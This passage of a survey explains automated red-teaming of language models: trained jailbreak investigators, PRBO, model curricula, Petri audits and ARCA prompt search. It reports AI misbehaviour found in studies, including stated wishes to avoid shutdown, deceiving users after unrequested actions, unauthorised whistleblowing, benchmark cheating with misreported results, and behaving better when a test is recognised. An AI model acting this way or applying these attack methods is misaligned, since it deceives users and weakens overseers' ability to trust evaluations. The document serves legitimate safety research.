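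With both weights set to 1, the objective has a neat interpretation. The logarithms combine, and

$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\log p_m(y)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid y)\,\|\,p_m(\cdot\mid y)\big)\Big]$$

The investigator can't affect the first part, and the second is best when the divergence is zero, so the ideal investigator samples from $p_m(x\mid y)$. This is the distribution over prompts $x$ that could have led the model to write $y$, and by Bayes' rule it is proportional to $p_m(x)\,p_m(y\mid x)$. The prior $p_m(x)$ is how common the prompt is as text, and the likelihood $p_m(y\mid x)$ is how likely the model is to produce $y$ when given that prompt.

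In an invented example, the repetition prompt produces the text 90% of the time and the continuation prompt 60% of the time, but the continuation prompt is three times as common in ordinary text. If these are the only two prompts, the posterior probability is one third for repetition and two thirds for continuation. Maximising the reward alone would put all the probability on repetition.

In practice, Li and colleagues moved away from the Bayesian setting, using β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.1 in their first experiment. The best investigator is then proportional to $p_m(y\mid x)^{1.67}\,p_m(x)^{0.17}$, which gives effectiveness much more weight than fluency. The split in the example becomes roughly 62% to 38% in favour of repetition, so the investigator still uses both strategies.

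### Training in three stages

Finding a prompt that produces a given response is hard, so Li and colleagues started with ordinary prompts from a dataset. They ran the target model once on each prompt, recorded its response, and fine-tuned the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. For the jailbreaking tests, they used about 110,000 pairs built from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. An investigator trained this way writes prompts on the right subject, but they rarely produce the exact target response.

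**Preference optimisation.** The next stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs of which one is better. The investigator writes several prompts for the same target text. In each pair, the winner $x^w$ is the prompt that makes the text more probable and the loser $x^l$ is the other. For any prompt *x*, let

$$\rho(x)=\log\frac{p_\theta(x\mid y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid y)}$$

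where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the investigator as it stood before the update, so that ρ measures how much more likely the prompt has become. Training then maximises the average of $\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(x^w)-\rho(x^l)]\big)$, which raises winners relative to losers. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the investigator to its earlier version.

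DPO approximately optimises the full objective, but it forces β₁ and β₂ to be equal, so a researcher can't put more weight on variety without also putting more on fluency. Some runs ended in mode collapse, with the investigator mostly writing requests to repeat the target.

**Frank-Wolfe rounds.** To separate the two weights, Li and colleagues adapted an optimisation algorithm that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956. It repeatedly replaces a difficult objective with a straight-line approximation, solves the easier problem, and mixes the solution into a running average. Here each solution is a new investigator. It starts again from the model trained on reversed pairs, and DPO trains it with the reward

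$$r_i(x)=\log\frac{p_m(y\mid x)}{\bar p_{i-1}(x\mid y)^{\lambda}},\qquad \lambda=\beta_1-\beta_2$$

where $\bar p_{i-1}$ is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. The denominator comes from differentiating the entropy, and it makes a prompt worth less if earlier investigators were likely to write it. With λ at 0.5, suppose the earlier rounds gave a repetition prompt a probability of one in a hundred and some new prompt one in ten billion. The new prompt can then win the comparison even if it makes the target text nearly 10,000 times less probable.

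This resembles Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards, but it judges novelty by the probabilities that earlier investigators assign to a question rather than by comparing the question with a record of those they wrote. It also produces separate models that tend to use different strategies, and a tester can run these models side by side.

### Does the variety help?

The cleanest test used 4,096 passages that a pretrained Llama 3.1 8B had written as continuations of web text, so each passage was known to have an effective prompt. Scores closer to zero are better, and higher entropy means more variety.

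| Investigator | Average score | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds mixed | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

The mixture does worse on average than DPO alone because it includes the weaker rounds. But its best prompt is better, presumably because one strategy can elicit passages that another can't. For a passage about red pandas, the first round produced a prompt that nearly copied the passage, the second produced a fact sheet with the animal's size and weight, and the third produced the start of a news report about a study. The mixture is therefore the better choice for someone who can test several prompts per goal, but DPO is better if only one can be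 tested.

Li and colleagues then tried AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' set of harmful strings and requests. For the requests, they used affirmative openings as the target texts, as in GCG. They also had a judge rate the full response from 1 to 10 during training, because the investigator could otherwise earn its reward by eliciting the opening even if the rest of the response didn't answer the request. One of the low-scoring examples in the judge's instructions is a reply that agrees to explain how to make a bomb and then describes baking a cake.

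With 25 candidate prompts per goal, the investigator succeeded on all 50 requests in an AdvBench subset against Llama 3.1 8B and elicited 98.8% of 574 exact strings. The mixed investigator reached 98% on the requests, with about seven times the entropy of DPO alone. A much smaller, one-billion-parameter investigator reached 84%.

There are reasons to discount the 100% somewhat. It is usually compared with GCG's 56%, but Zou and colleagues were attacking Llama 2, and Li and colleagues say that the numbers aren't directly comparable. The training goals also closely resembled the test goals, since the researchers generated 5,000 of them by showing a language model examples from AdvBench and asking for more. And the result for exact strings is little evidence of danger, because the successful prompts shown in the paper contain the string and order the model to repeat it, so the user already has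 the harmful text.

The researchers also tested the prompts on models the investigator had not trained against. The last column shows the results when they built the reversed pairs from UltraChat, a dataset of machine-written conversations, instead of WildChat.

| Model | Exact strings | Requests | Requests, machine-written pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (training target) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
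| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the system prompt | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the user's message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

Transfer within the Llama family hardly depended on the dataset, but most of the transfer to commercial models disappeared without WildChat. Li and colleagues warn that WildChat may contain jailbreaks written by people, so the investigator had probably learned some human tricks that work on many models. The tricks it discovered through its own training seem to have been more specific to Llama.

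### From exact strings to written rubrics

Most behaviours that developers worry about don't correspond to any single text, so Li and colleagues let the tester describe the behaviour in a rubric. The rubric consists of a question *R* about the response and the answer *a* that the tester is looking for. A judge reads the response *y*, and the reward is $\log p_v(a\mid R,y)$, the log probability it assigns to *a*.

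An investigator trained directly on this reward scored −1.13 on a test with ordinary rubrics, no better than one trained only on reversed pairs. Splitting the problem into two steps worked better. One model writes a response that would satisfy the rubric, and the investigator then looks for a prompt that produces that response. This raised the score to −0.70, slightly above the −0.77 of the real prompts behind the test. Both steps have the same form as the problem with exact strings, so the same training works for both. The split probably helped because a judge's verdict barely changes until a prompt nearly works, whereas the probability of a particular text rises gradually. Geisler and colleagues dropped the fixed target text because it was a poor proxy for harm. This method uses a fixed text as an intermediate step, but a model writes it to suit the rubric.

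To test for hallucination, Li and colleagues turned false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, into 3,600 rubrics for judging whether a response supported the false answer. To test for aberrant behaviour, they used GPT-4o to extract 3,804 descriptions from the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of 25 prompts elicited the target behaviour.

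| Investigator | Hallucinations | Aberrant behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs only | 81.7% | 75.5% |
| DPO | 83.7% | 80.6% |
| All rounds mixed | 85.2% | 80.7% |

Pooling 75 prompts from three rounds raised the hallucination figure to 93%. Both headline numbers depend heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability α, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is $1-(1-\alpha)^N$, so if every rubric were equally hard, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would be enough to reach 85% in 25 attempts. The later training stages added 3.5 points for hallucinations, so most of the result comes from reversed pairs and repeated sampling.

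Some of the successes also don't show a failure of the target model. For the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote a melodramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the target model played along. The judge counted this as support for the claim, though most readers would call it fiction. One of the prompts for aberrant behaviour asked the model to rewrite a text from the perspective of someone who struggles to let go of things. Doing this well is evidence of following instructions rather than of a disorder. The rubrics described only the response, without its context, so a response to an ordinary role-play request could satisfy them. A more worrying success came from a neutral question about bullfighting, which led the model to suggest that the colour of the cape provokes the bull.

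*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* aims at the same posterior without training an investigator. The tester gives a diffusion language model a fixed response, and the model fills in a prompt that could have come before it. The tester draws several prompts this way and tries them on the target model. The formula above gives the chance that one works. Because it skips training, the method can't learn from the target model's responses.

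### When the reward is almost always zero

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can look safe in a small test and still produce dangerous output once it handles billions of requests. Rare failures are therefore worth finding, but it is hard to train an attacker to elicit them. If one prompt in a million works and the attacker writes 64 prompts per update, more than 99.99% of updates will contain no successful prompt to learn from.

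*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this problem in a game where a language model has to learn to switch rules after a failure. When switching was rare before training, each run either learned it fully or not at all. The model never learned one switch with the original amount of experience, but could learn it with four to eight times as much. The researchers had predicted this by counting how many batches would contain a useful success. More sampling can therefore solve the problem when successes are merely uncommon, but a well-defended model may require more than is practical.

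Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab to which several of the investigator's developers belong, proposed a smoother reward in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). They sample the response from a separate proposal model *q*, which shows the behaviour more readily than the target model does. They then correct for the substitution. Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, give the reward as

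$$\hat R(x,y)=\lambda\,S(x,y)-\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p_m(y\mid x)}$$

*S* is the judge's score, which is 0 for a perfect example of the behaviour and negative otherwise. The logarithm compares how likely the response is under the proposal model and under the target model.

Suppose the proposal model writes a perfect example after each of two prompts, with a log probability of −20 both times. If the target model gives the same responses log probabilities of −60 and −35, the rewards are −40 and −15. Sampling the target model directly would very likely not produce the behaviour for either prompt, so both would get a reward of zero. With the smoother reward, the attacker can learn that the second prompt is much closer to eliciting the behaviour.

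The reward is also a bound. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big]\;\le\;\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_m}\big[e^{\lambda S(x,y)}\big]$$

The right-hand side depends only on the target model. When *S* runs from −100 to 0 and λ is about 1, $e^{\lambda S}$ equals 1 for a perfect response and almost 0 for a clearly imperfect one, so the right-hand side is close to the log probability of a perfect response. Raising the average reward therefore raises a lower bound on the rate of the real behaviour. Transluce calls this bound the propensity bound (PRBO). It can be far below the true rate if the proposal model writes responses that the target model never would.

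According to a summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Transluce used PRBO on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that several encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann describes one such case, in which the investigator wrote a message from a depressed user asking for help. She adds that the method finds situations that might elicit a behaviour but doesn't measure how often they arise in real use. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this by searching for categories of user query that lead a model to violate its character specification. A category can be broad enough to include queries that real users send, even if none of them ever sends a particular optimised prompt.

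Defenders face the same difficulty, because ordinary reinforcement learning soon stops sampling a model's worst responses and so can't make them any rarer. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a proposal model to find those responses so that the main model can learn to avoid them.

### A curriculum of target models

Burzyński and colleagues keep the judge's ordinary score as the reward and change the target model instead. They prepare a series of versions of the target, ranging from one that rarely refuses to the original. The investigator trains against the easiest version until its average score passes a threshold, then moves to the next. This way, enough prompts should succeed at every stage for the investigator to learn from. When the researchers used too few intermediate versions, all three runs reached the original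 model but failed against it. The method requires white-box access because it modifies the target model's weights.

They tested it on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals, explosives and illegal drugs, with two open-weight targets, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A response counted as a success only if it met every criterion in a strict rubric. For the first experiment, they chose behaviours that an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed to elicit in about 5,000 attempts, and trained a separate investigator for each. The curriculum had the highest average success rate in all 12 combinations of behaviour and target, but its averages ranged from below 1% to 61%, and some runs against Gemma had no successes. Direct reinforcement learning and PRBO each failed in almost every combination.

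In the second experiment, each investigator trained on eight behaviours at once and then tried to elicit 39 others. The figures are average success rates per attempt on those 39.

| Training method | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum of models | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| PRBO | 60.0% | 62.8% |

PRBO, which had nearly always failed on single behaviours, now came first on both targets. Against gpt-oss-120b, the curriculum did slightly worse than using no special method. Burzyński and colleagues think a mixed set of goals can act as a natural curriculum, since an investigator that learns the easy ones gets better at the hard ones. This fits the results for gpt-oss-120b, where many of the behaviours were easy to elicit from the start.

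It doesn't fully explain PRBO's reversal. In the single-behaviour runs, the investigator often kept refusing to write attack prompts. When those refusals were removed before training, only one of three runs succeeded, and quadrupling the number of prompts per update led to no successes. PRBO was also very sensitive to its settings. In a search over settings for one behaviour, one configuration succeeded on about 20% of attempts, another on less than 1%, and the rest on none. The experiments used a different proposal model and smaller batches than Transluce had, so they are weak evidence about how PRBO performs at its best. A tester with one hard goal should probably try the curriculum, and a tester with many related goals should try PRBO first. A single-behaviour run costs roughly $50 and a run on several behaviours roughly $200, so trying both is affordable.

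### Goals of a kind the attacker hasn't seen

The 39 behaviours were new to the investigator, but all were requests for the same kind of instructions. In April 2026, NVIDIA researchers set a harder test in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They took their goals from garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models, and held out some that safety datasets seldom cover. They also assumed that no good detector would be available during training.

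A large language model uses a one-line description of each goal to write specific examples of it, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric. An 8-billion-parameter attacker, Qwen3-8B, then uses the examples and disguises to write attacks, and a judge applies the rubric. The attacker receives the lowest of three rewards for output with no usable attack, the middle one for a failed attack, and the highest for a successful one. Because all the materials come from a description, a tester can give the trained attacker a new goal in one sentence.

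On familiar kinds of goal, the attacker that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the same model without training. On held-out goals it succeeded 29.35% of the time, compared with 20.87% for the untrained model. Another version reached 37.8% on the held-out goals, but the researchers could identify it only from the test results, so 29.35% is the fairer estimate.

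Part of the drop from 85% to 29% comes from a change in scoring. Rubrics and a judge determined success on the familiar goals, while garak's own detectors, mostly fixed rules, determined it on the reserved ones. On some reserved goals, even the untrained attacker never succeeded, because the generated examples had drifted from what the detector checked and so set the attacker a slightly different goal. Success on some reserved goals also peaked before training ended, a sign that the attacker was starting to specialise. The gain of about eight points shows that some attacking skill carries over between unrelated goals, but much less than the results within a single domain would suggest.

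### Attackers that learn the judge

In early experiments, the NVIDIA team trained an attacker on one goal, with one garak detector providing the reward. The attacker tended to write simpler attacks and to exploit the detector more often. When the team used many goals with a separate rubric for each, they found no significant examples of such exploitation. Exploiting a quirk in one rubric adds little reward when the next goal has a different rubric, so varying the rubrics probably helps prevent it. An attacker could still learn the general weaknesses of the judge, because the same model applied all the rubrics. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that even a rubric's wording and format can change the scores.

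To measure how much their results depended on the judge, Burzyński and colleagues had five other models rescore a sample of the responses. Different judges agreed on success or failure 77.7% to 89.6% of the time. The original judge agreed with itself 92.9% of the time when it scored the same responses twice. Some disagreements were about technical correctness, with one judge accepting instructions that another rejected as flawed. The original judge, gpt-oss-120b, was also one of the targets, and the other judges tended to give that target's responses lower scores. Even complete agreement wouldn't prove that the instructions were correct, and Burzyński and colleagues say they would probably need human experts to be confident of that.

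A tester can avoid part of this problem by training a model to have the behaviour in advance. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, and not to admit it when asked. The tester then knows what an investigator ought to find, and can recognise when the judge has wrongly scored an attempt as a success.

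## Model-written evaluations and Petri: generated tests for falsehood, sycophancy and deception

A language model can write test questions without any extra training, as in the DeepMind team's zero-shot test of its chatbot, and a program can discard the bad ones. Three later projects used generated tests to look for falsehood, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and deception. Only *Explore, Establish, Exploit* trains its attacker, using reinforcement learning. Model-written evaluations and Anthropic's tool Petri generate tests and select among them without changing any model's weights.

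### Letting a model write the questionnaire

In December 2022, Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. For the simplest tests, they described a trait to a language model and had it write some statements that a person with the trait would accept and some that the person would reject. A second model estimated how well each statement fitted its label, and the team kept those with the most confident estimates. The target model then answered yes or no to each statement.

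This classifier checks the questions, whereas DeepMind's judged free-form replies later in the pipeline. People can therefore inspect the finished test before using it. Crowdworkers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. The project produced 154 datasets.

For the sycophancy tests, a model wrote short biographies that revealed a user's outlook, such as political conservatism, and followed each with a question on which people disagree. An answer counted as sycophantic if it matched the view such a user would probably hold. Larger models gave more of these answers, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, gave them more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about language-processing research. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards responses that people prefer, had little effect on sycophancy.

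Larger models were also more likely to say they wanted to acquire resources and keep their goals unchanged. More training on human feedback made models more likely to say they wanted to avoid shutdown, and it strengthened the political views they expressed on gun rights and immigration.

These findings describe what models from 2022 said. A model that says it would resist shutdown may not resist when someone shuts it down. It is more worrying if a model gives the reassuring answer and then resists, which a questionnaire can't detect.

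### Defining falsehood before searching for it

A questionnaire also requires a researcher to name the trait in advance. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, started with only a rough idea of what failure would look like. They argue that if a classifier can already recognise failures, a developer could use it to filter the model's training data or outputs, leaving little for red-teaming to add. This somewhat overstates the case, because a filter doesn't show developers what provokes the failures. But they are right that using an existing classifier fixes the definition of failure before anyone has looked at the model.

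Their method has three steps:

1. **Explore.** Sample many outputs from the target model, group similar ones using the model's internal activations, and draw from every group to get a varied set.
2. **Establish.** Have people label the set, and train five classifiers on the labels.
3. **Exploit.** Use reinforcement learning to train an attacker whose prompts lead to outputs that the classifiers score as failures.

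The attacker also earns a reward for prompts that differ from others in the same batch, a forerunner of Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards.

A trial run used GPT-2-xl, a small OpenAI model, with an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labellers. The attacker raised the share of toxic outputs from under 1% to an average of 31%. Without the diversity reward, it wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you". None of them drew a toxic output, whereas DeepMind's attacker kept succeeding after it collapsed.

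In the main experiment, the researchers looked for false statements from a version of GPT-3. They prompted the model for interesting facts and had two people label each of 20,000 statements according to common knowledge. That standard is easier to apply than truth, but it counts common misconceptions as true, including the claim that camels store water in their humps. After reading the outputs, the researchers added a third label, "neither", because many statements were vague, obscure or matters of opinion. The resulting dataset, CommonClaim, is 60% true, 22% false and 18% neither. The two labellers agreed on 60.5% of statements and directly contradicted each other on 11.7%.

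For comparison, Casper and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers on CREAK, an existing dataset of about 11,500 claims labeled only true or false, and ran the same attack.

| Classifiers trained on | Ordinary statements rated false | Outputs under attack rated false | What the attack produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonClaim | 30% | 74% | Political claims, often garbled |
| CREAK | 61% | 95% | Toxic and violent text, neither true nor false |

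The CREAK attack failed despite its better scores, because its outputs showed no tendency to be untrue. A classifier with only two labels has to assign one of them even to text that makes no claim, and the attacker found text that the classifier reliably labeled "false".

The missing label is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers also trained classifiers on labels from ChatGPT, which included "neither", and the attacker exploited those classifiers too. ChatGPT's labels matched the human ones on only about 54% of statements. The human labels seem to have added judgement about this particular model's outputs, as well as an extra category.

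The 74% for CommonClaim is less reliable than it looks because it comes from the same classifiers that rewarded the attacker, and they correctly identified only 44% of common-knowledge falsehoods in held-out statements. Casper and colleagues reply that the classifiers need only provide a useful reward, not high accuracy. They also note that the training data contained very little about politics. Among the statements labelled false, none mentioned Republicans and only one mentioned Barack Obama. They take the attacker's political prompts as a sign that the classifiers had generalised. But the classifiers may instead have been unreliable on a subject that was rare in their training data, and this may have led the attacker to produce political prompts. Several of the published outputs are sentence fragments that would be hard to call true or false. People could check the result by labelling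 a sample of the final outputs.

### Petri: a tester that holds a conversation

A single question is a poor test for deception, which usually requires a situation with something to hide and someone to hide it from. Anthropic released Petri, the Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, in October 2025 to generate such situations. A researcher describes what to test in a seed instruction, written in ordinary language. An auditor model then plans the test and simulates the situation for the target model. It writes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), plays the user, and invents tools and their results. It can also insert text as if the target had written it, or roll the conversation back and try another approach. A judge model scores the finished transcripts on qualities such as deception, sycophancy and self-preservation, so that people can read the worst ones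 first.

Petri's auditor adapts within a conversation but learns nothing from one audit to the next, so it has less opportunity than a trained attacker to discover the judge's weaknesses. It is also less able to find failures that a capable model wouldn't think of by itself.

In the first published test, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Average scores for overall misaligned behaviour ranged from about 0.15 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best, slightly ahead of GPT-5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were among the worst. All the models averaged below about 0.08 for deceiving users, which doesn't establish that deception is rare. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that absolute scores depend on how many seeds give a model a chance to show the behaviour, so they are useful mainly for comparing models.

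Because a seed is only text, a researcher can change one detail and run the test again. Anthropic did this to study whistleblowing, in which a model doing a routine office task finds evidence of wrongdoing and reports it to outsiders without permission. Models blew the whistle less when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, or when the company's leaders weren't involved. GPT-5's whistleblowing score fell from about 0.25 to under 0.05 when the prompt no longer encouraged independent action. Some models tried to report "wrongdoing" that the scenario described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which an average score wouldn't have revealed. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

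The second version, released in January 2026, has 181 seeds. Anthropic ran each seed with two auditors from different companies and had three judges score every transcript, which reduces the influence of any one model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results overall. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misrepresenting it when questioned.

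Anthropic has since released a third version of Petri and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people outside the company will see the results as neutral. This was sensible, because Petri's first published ranking put Anthropic's own model on top. Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute also uses it.

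Anthropic's internal audits follow the same design on a larger scale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, describes about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios. Some sessions gave the target real tools on isolated computers. The model scored slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. It was less sycophantic than earlier models and less likely to say it had finished a task when it hadn't. But it was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt asked it to and the harm seemed low. These results are consistent because the audit's score for user deception counts only deception that nobody requested.

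An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, was both the judge and one of the two investigators, so the audit could share that model's blind spots. Anthropic also acknowledges that most sessions are in English, few are very long, and the investigator has to play any other AI agents in the scenario. Anthropic regards missing rare behaviours as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. A behaviour that occurs in one session out of 10,000, for example, has about a two-in-three chance of never appearing in 4,100 sessions.

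### Whether the target can tell

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. This caveat applies to Sonnet 4.5's first place, since the model often speculated that it was being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two sources of suspicion. Environment-driven suspicion comes from poor simulation, such as an implausible user or a fake-looking tool result, and a better simulation can remove it. Task-driven suspicion comes from the request itself. A model may reasonably suspect a test when someone asks it to help make its successor more obedient, but testing how it handles such requests requires making them. If real requests of this kind would arouse the same suspicion, the test may still be representative.

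The researchers measured models' awareness of being tested by counting how often a model mentioned, unprompted, that it might be in a test, and by asking models to tell audit transcripts from real ones. To make the audits more realistic, they replaced Petri's improvised tools with a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. They built the imitation by inspecting the requests Claude Code sends. The real transcripts came from their own institute's use of Claude Code.

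Models had trouble telling audits of ordinary coding tasks from real transcripts. When shown one of each side by side, the best model picked out the audit 62% of the time, and most models did worse than chance. But the models could recognise the audits that offered a chance to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. A grading model had flagged some transcripts as sabotage attempts, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Because the models could recognise these tests, the result is only modest evidence that they wouldn't sabotage real research.

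How often a model says it suspects a test is also a poor guide to how well it can recognise one. Without reasoning, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. With reasoning, the figures were 17.1% and 36.3%. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly, Opus was slightly better at identifying the sabotage tests.

Petri's rollback feature makes a target's suspicion even harder to measure. In an invented example, a target voices suspicion in 30% of attempts, and the auditor rolls back whenever this happens, up to twice. Only 2.7% of audits (0.3³) then end with a suspicious target, although 30% contain one at some point. Averaging each audit's share of suspicious branches gives about 17%. Souly and colleagues therefore report all three kinds of figure. They also warn that an auditor may be selecting branches whose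 suspicion it fails to notice, though they expect this effect to be small for now.

Petri 2.0 tackles the problem in two ways. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if the message looks unrealistic. Anthropic also rewrote the seeds, adding background detail and making the opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. On Claude models, the classifier alone cut spoken awareness by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and the two together by 47.3%. Anthropic expects unspoken awareness to have fallen as well, but has no concrete evidence of how much. Some targets also took fewer surprising actions on their own initiative, apparently because they missed the better-hidden opportunities, so a lower score in these cases doesn't mean that the target noticed an opportunity and declined it.

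Real deployment material makes Petri's simulations more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. This raised Petri's average "realism win rate", the share of comparisons in which a judge picks the audit as the real transcript, from 4.6% to 32.8%. A perfect imitation would score 50%. Dish, an add-on from Meridian Labs, goes further and runs the target inside the software that surrounds it in actual use.

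Awareness of being tested may have little effect on how some models behave. In Kissane and colleagues' reward-hacking audits, more realistic material didn't significantly change how often models cheated. Misaligned behaviour also stayed broadly similar for most models when Anthropic added its realism measures. These results are mildly reassuring about those models, although even the improved audits were still recognisable as tests.

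*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) provides less comforting evidence. It added one line to a coding task that tempts models to cheat, identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on one task, and an explicit announcement is a much stronger cue than a slightly odd tool result. The investigation also found a problem for judges. Some of the cheating that an automatic grader flagged looked at first like grader error, because Fable 5.2 had misreported the numbers in its own code.

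Anthropic now also uses interpretability tools to look for a model's internal awareness that it is being tested, which can catch suspicion the model never voices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that these tools linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount a good score. Running the same scenarios with the model's awareness artificially raised and lowered would measure the effect more directly than counting the transcripts in which awareness appears.

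## ARCA and adversarial compression: prompt search for auditing and for measuring memorisation

Petri's auditor can only create situations that a language model would generate. A search over tokens doesn't have this limit, so it can find failures that neither a person nor a model would have predicted. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) audited models this way in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, a few months before GCG appeared, using an algorithm called ARCA (autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent).

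### Searching for the prompt and the output together

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a harmless prompt can lead to a toxic response. GCG can't search for this directly, because it needs the wording of the response in advance. Jones and colleagues instead score each pair of a prompt *x* and an output *o* with a function φ(*x*, *o*), and look for a high-scoring pair in which *o* is the model's greedy response to *x*. For example, to find French prompts that lead to English outputs, they define φ as the sum of a score for how French the prompt is and a score for how English the output is.

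The condition that the model really gives this response has no gradient, so ARCA replaces it with a log probability:

$$\max_{x,\,o}\;\phi(x,o)+\lambda\log p(o\mid x)$$

If the whole output has a probability above 0.5, so does each of its tokens. Each is therefore the most probable token at its position, and the output must be the greedy response. In practice, much lower probabilities are often enough. The program checks the actual greedy response during the search and stops when it matches the output and φ is high enough.

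ARCA can edit the output directly towards the target behaviour and look for a prompt that makes the model produce that output. The auditor could instead search over prompts alone and score whatever the model produces, but if the behaviour is rare, almost every prompt scores badly and the scores give the search little guidance.

The algorithm goes through the positions in the prompt and the output in turn, changing one token at a time. At each position it ranks the whole vocabulary with a cheap estimate, tests the best 32 tokens exactly and keeps the winner. AutoPrompt does much the same, but its estimate breaks down for output tokens. The gradient at an output token reflects how that token affects the probability of *later* tokens. It carries no information about how likely the model was to write the token in the first place, and for the last token the gradient of the log probability is zero.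 ARCA therefore splits the log probability at position *i*:

$$\log p(o\mid x)=\log p(o_1,\dots,o_i\mid x)+\log p(o_{i+1},\dots,o_n\mid x,o_1,\dots,o_i)$$

One forward pass gives the exact first term for every candidate token, since the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Only the second term and φ need a gradient estimate. ARCA computes this estimate at 32 randomly chosen tokens and averages the results, whereas AutoPrompt uses only the current token. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging reduces noise and gives a better estimate across the whole vocabulary.

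### What ARCA found

Jones and colleagues audited two models, GPT-2 with 762 million parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion. They began with fixed outputs, 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens, and didn't allow a prompt to share any token with its output, since the model could then copy it. All the optimisers failed more often than they succeeded on three-token comments. For some comments, there may be no prompt that makes the model produce them, so the researchers also calculated success rates on only the comments that at least one optimiser run had elicited. By this measure, ARCA succeeded on 58% of three-token comments with GPT-2, AutoPrompt on 29% and GBDA on 4%. Because the outputs were fixed, ARCA's improvement over AutoPrompt came entirely from averaging the gradients.

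The team also searched for prompts that make a model output the names of the 100 US senators. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 58% for AutoPrompt. Some prompts exposed errors. For example, GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with the name of John Cornyn, who represents Texas. But many prompts were meaningless lists of capitalised words, so the researchers repeated the search with only lowercase tokens. ARCA's success rate fell to 55% and AutoPrompt's to 30%.

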